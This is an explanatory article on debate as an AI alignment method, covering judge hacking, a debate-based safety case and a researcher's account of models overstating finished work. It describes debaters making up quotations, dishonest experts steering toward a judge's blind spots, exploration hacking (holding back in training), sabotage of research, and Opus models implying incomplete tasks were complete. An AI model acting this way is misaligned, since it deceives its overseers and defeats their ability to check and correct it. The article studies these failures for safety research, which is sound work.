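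The researchers had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was too impressed by length. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. But a short limit could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake, much as Ought's 200-character quotations had.

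Another test used a weakened judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. A rebuttal from the solver helped the judge, and final accuracy almost matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. But the solver also learned to use capital letters and make accusations.

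Another experiment tested whether the critic could learn to lead the judge to the right verdict when rewarded for doing so. The critic improved only slowly, although a similar model learned to recognize correct solutions fairly well. The critic may therefore have been able to tell which answer was right but not to convince the judge of it. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

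Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no advantage over ordinary RLAIF. It also cites an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that imitated training by selecting the best of up to 20 attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic's arguments added little. The test may have been too weak, because selecting from so few attempts can't produce a strategy that the original model would almost never try.

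### Mistakes an expert can steer toward

The debates in these experiments were short. In a longer debate that keeps splitting the question into smaller ones, the experts also influence which small question the judge finally decides. This gives a dishonest expert more chances to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which an expert can learn to look for because the judge makes them every time the same kind of question comes up. Voudouris and colleagues describe this danger in work that Carro and colleagues cite.

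Suppose you decide 98% of possible final questions correctly, but always get the other 2% wrong. If the debate ended on a random question, a dishonest expert would win 2% of the time. If the expert can instead steer the debate to any of 100 questions, and your errors are scattered among them at random, there is an 87% chance that you will get at least one of them wrong. You therefore need to be right on every question the expert can reach, not just on average.

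A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If three people each independently misjudge a random 2% of questions, their majority would get about 0.12% wrong. The expert's chance of finding such a question among 100 falls from 87% with one judge to 11% with three. But an expert who can search 1,000 questions would still succeed 69% of the time against three judges. Five judges would reduce that to about 7%.

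These figures depend on the jurors making mistakes on different questions. If all the jurors get the same 1% of questions wrong, an expert who can reach 100 questions has at least a 63% chance of finding one the jury gets wrong, however large the jury is.

The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues don't settle how well this would work, because their experts defended fixed statements and couldn't search for a question that would fool the jury. A stronger test would train experts against the jury and check whether they found errors that most jurors share.

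### A safety case based on debate

Training might keep bad answers rare enough to tolerate, even if it can't remove them all. A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system won't cause unacceptable harm where its developers plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

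One copy of the system would discuss ideas with the developers but couldn't run code. Another would work in a data center with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and send back something like a research paper. The developers would then reset the data center. They would not ask questions that depend on value judgments.

The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy.
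2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives bad answers no more than a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction below a limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The third claim is necessary because the system may meet new kinds of questions or behave well only during training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep holding debates about its answers and actions and retraining it on the results.

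Christiano bounds how much harm could occur before retraining corrects it. With a perfect reward, the total loss compared with a well-behaved system grows no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from a single bad decision, k is the delay before retraining and T is the total number of decisions.

Suppose ρ is $100, k is 10 decisions, and the constant in front of the formula is 1. The loss is then at most $100,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $10 per decision, and at most $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 per decision. The bound becomes more useful as the number of decisions grows, but only if no single mistake causes a very large loss, so it is almost useless to a patient who will decide about surgery once.

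The fourth claim is hard to satisfy even when the error rate is small. If ε is 1%, a system that gives 1,000 answers may give 10 bad ones. A malicious system could save these for the most important experiments, so the setting has to be safe even if the 10 bad answers are the worst possible ones.

The first claim fails if the system deliberately underperforms during training. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could protect a dishonest habit by never making the argument that would expose it. This is called exploration hacking. For example, if a model makes a certain objection once in a billion debates, a million debates have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. The developers might then think training had reached its limit when a better strategy was still available.

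Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether a debater is holding back. One is to freeze a debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, there is less reason to suspect it was holding back. Another is to take many samples from a trusted model, keep the best ones and see how much better they score. But nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues don't think developers can currently make a strong case for safety this way.

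The second claim depends on human judges who reliably reward correct answers, without systematic errors, and on a debate procedure that stops obfuscated arguments from winning. Buhl and colleagues had the prover–estimator procedure in mind. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to use it on long reasoning problems with checkable answers. They present the result as a case of incentive misalignment, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

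### How current models handle work that is hard to check

Outside these experiments, some people who use AI systems for research say they already see signs of training for approval. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, is one researcher's account of working mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often left parts unfinished, especially the trickier ones, then described their work in a way that implied it was complete. When the researcher asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not.

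Review by another copy of the model helped, but the reviewers were often too trusting. A run that cheated could look better than one that had made more progress, and misleading reports sometimes fooled even reviewers told to look for that kind of cheating. This is a practical example of the problem with AI judges, although the reviews took place after training and were not used to reward the model that wrote the report.

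According to the same account, many people disagree with this picture, especially employees of AI companies, who think current models sincerely try to do what they should. Anthropic's own reports also described the two models more favorably. People may disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. The researcher often left models to work alone for long periods on unusually difficult problems, and expected these failures to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Others had told the researcher that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less capable on vaguely specified tasks.

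The cause is also uncertain. The researcher suspects that training rewarded answers that looked good on tasks the graders couldn't check well, but these observations don't rule out other explanations. A model may leave a task unfinished because the task is beyond its ability, or it may believe its own excuse for stopping. The researcher had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct, obviously intentional lies, and did not think they were pursuing a hidden plan.

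A forecast in Redwood Research's account could help settle part of the disagreement. The Redwood researcher gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone, but thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking an answer may be little easier than producing one.
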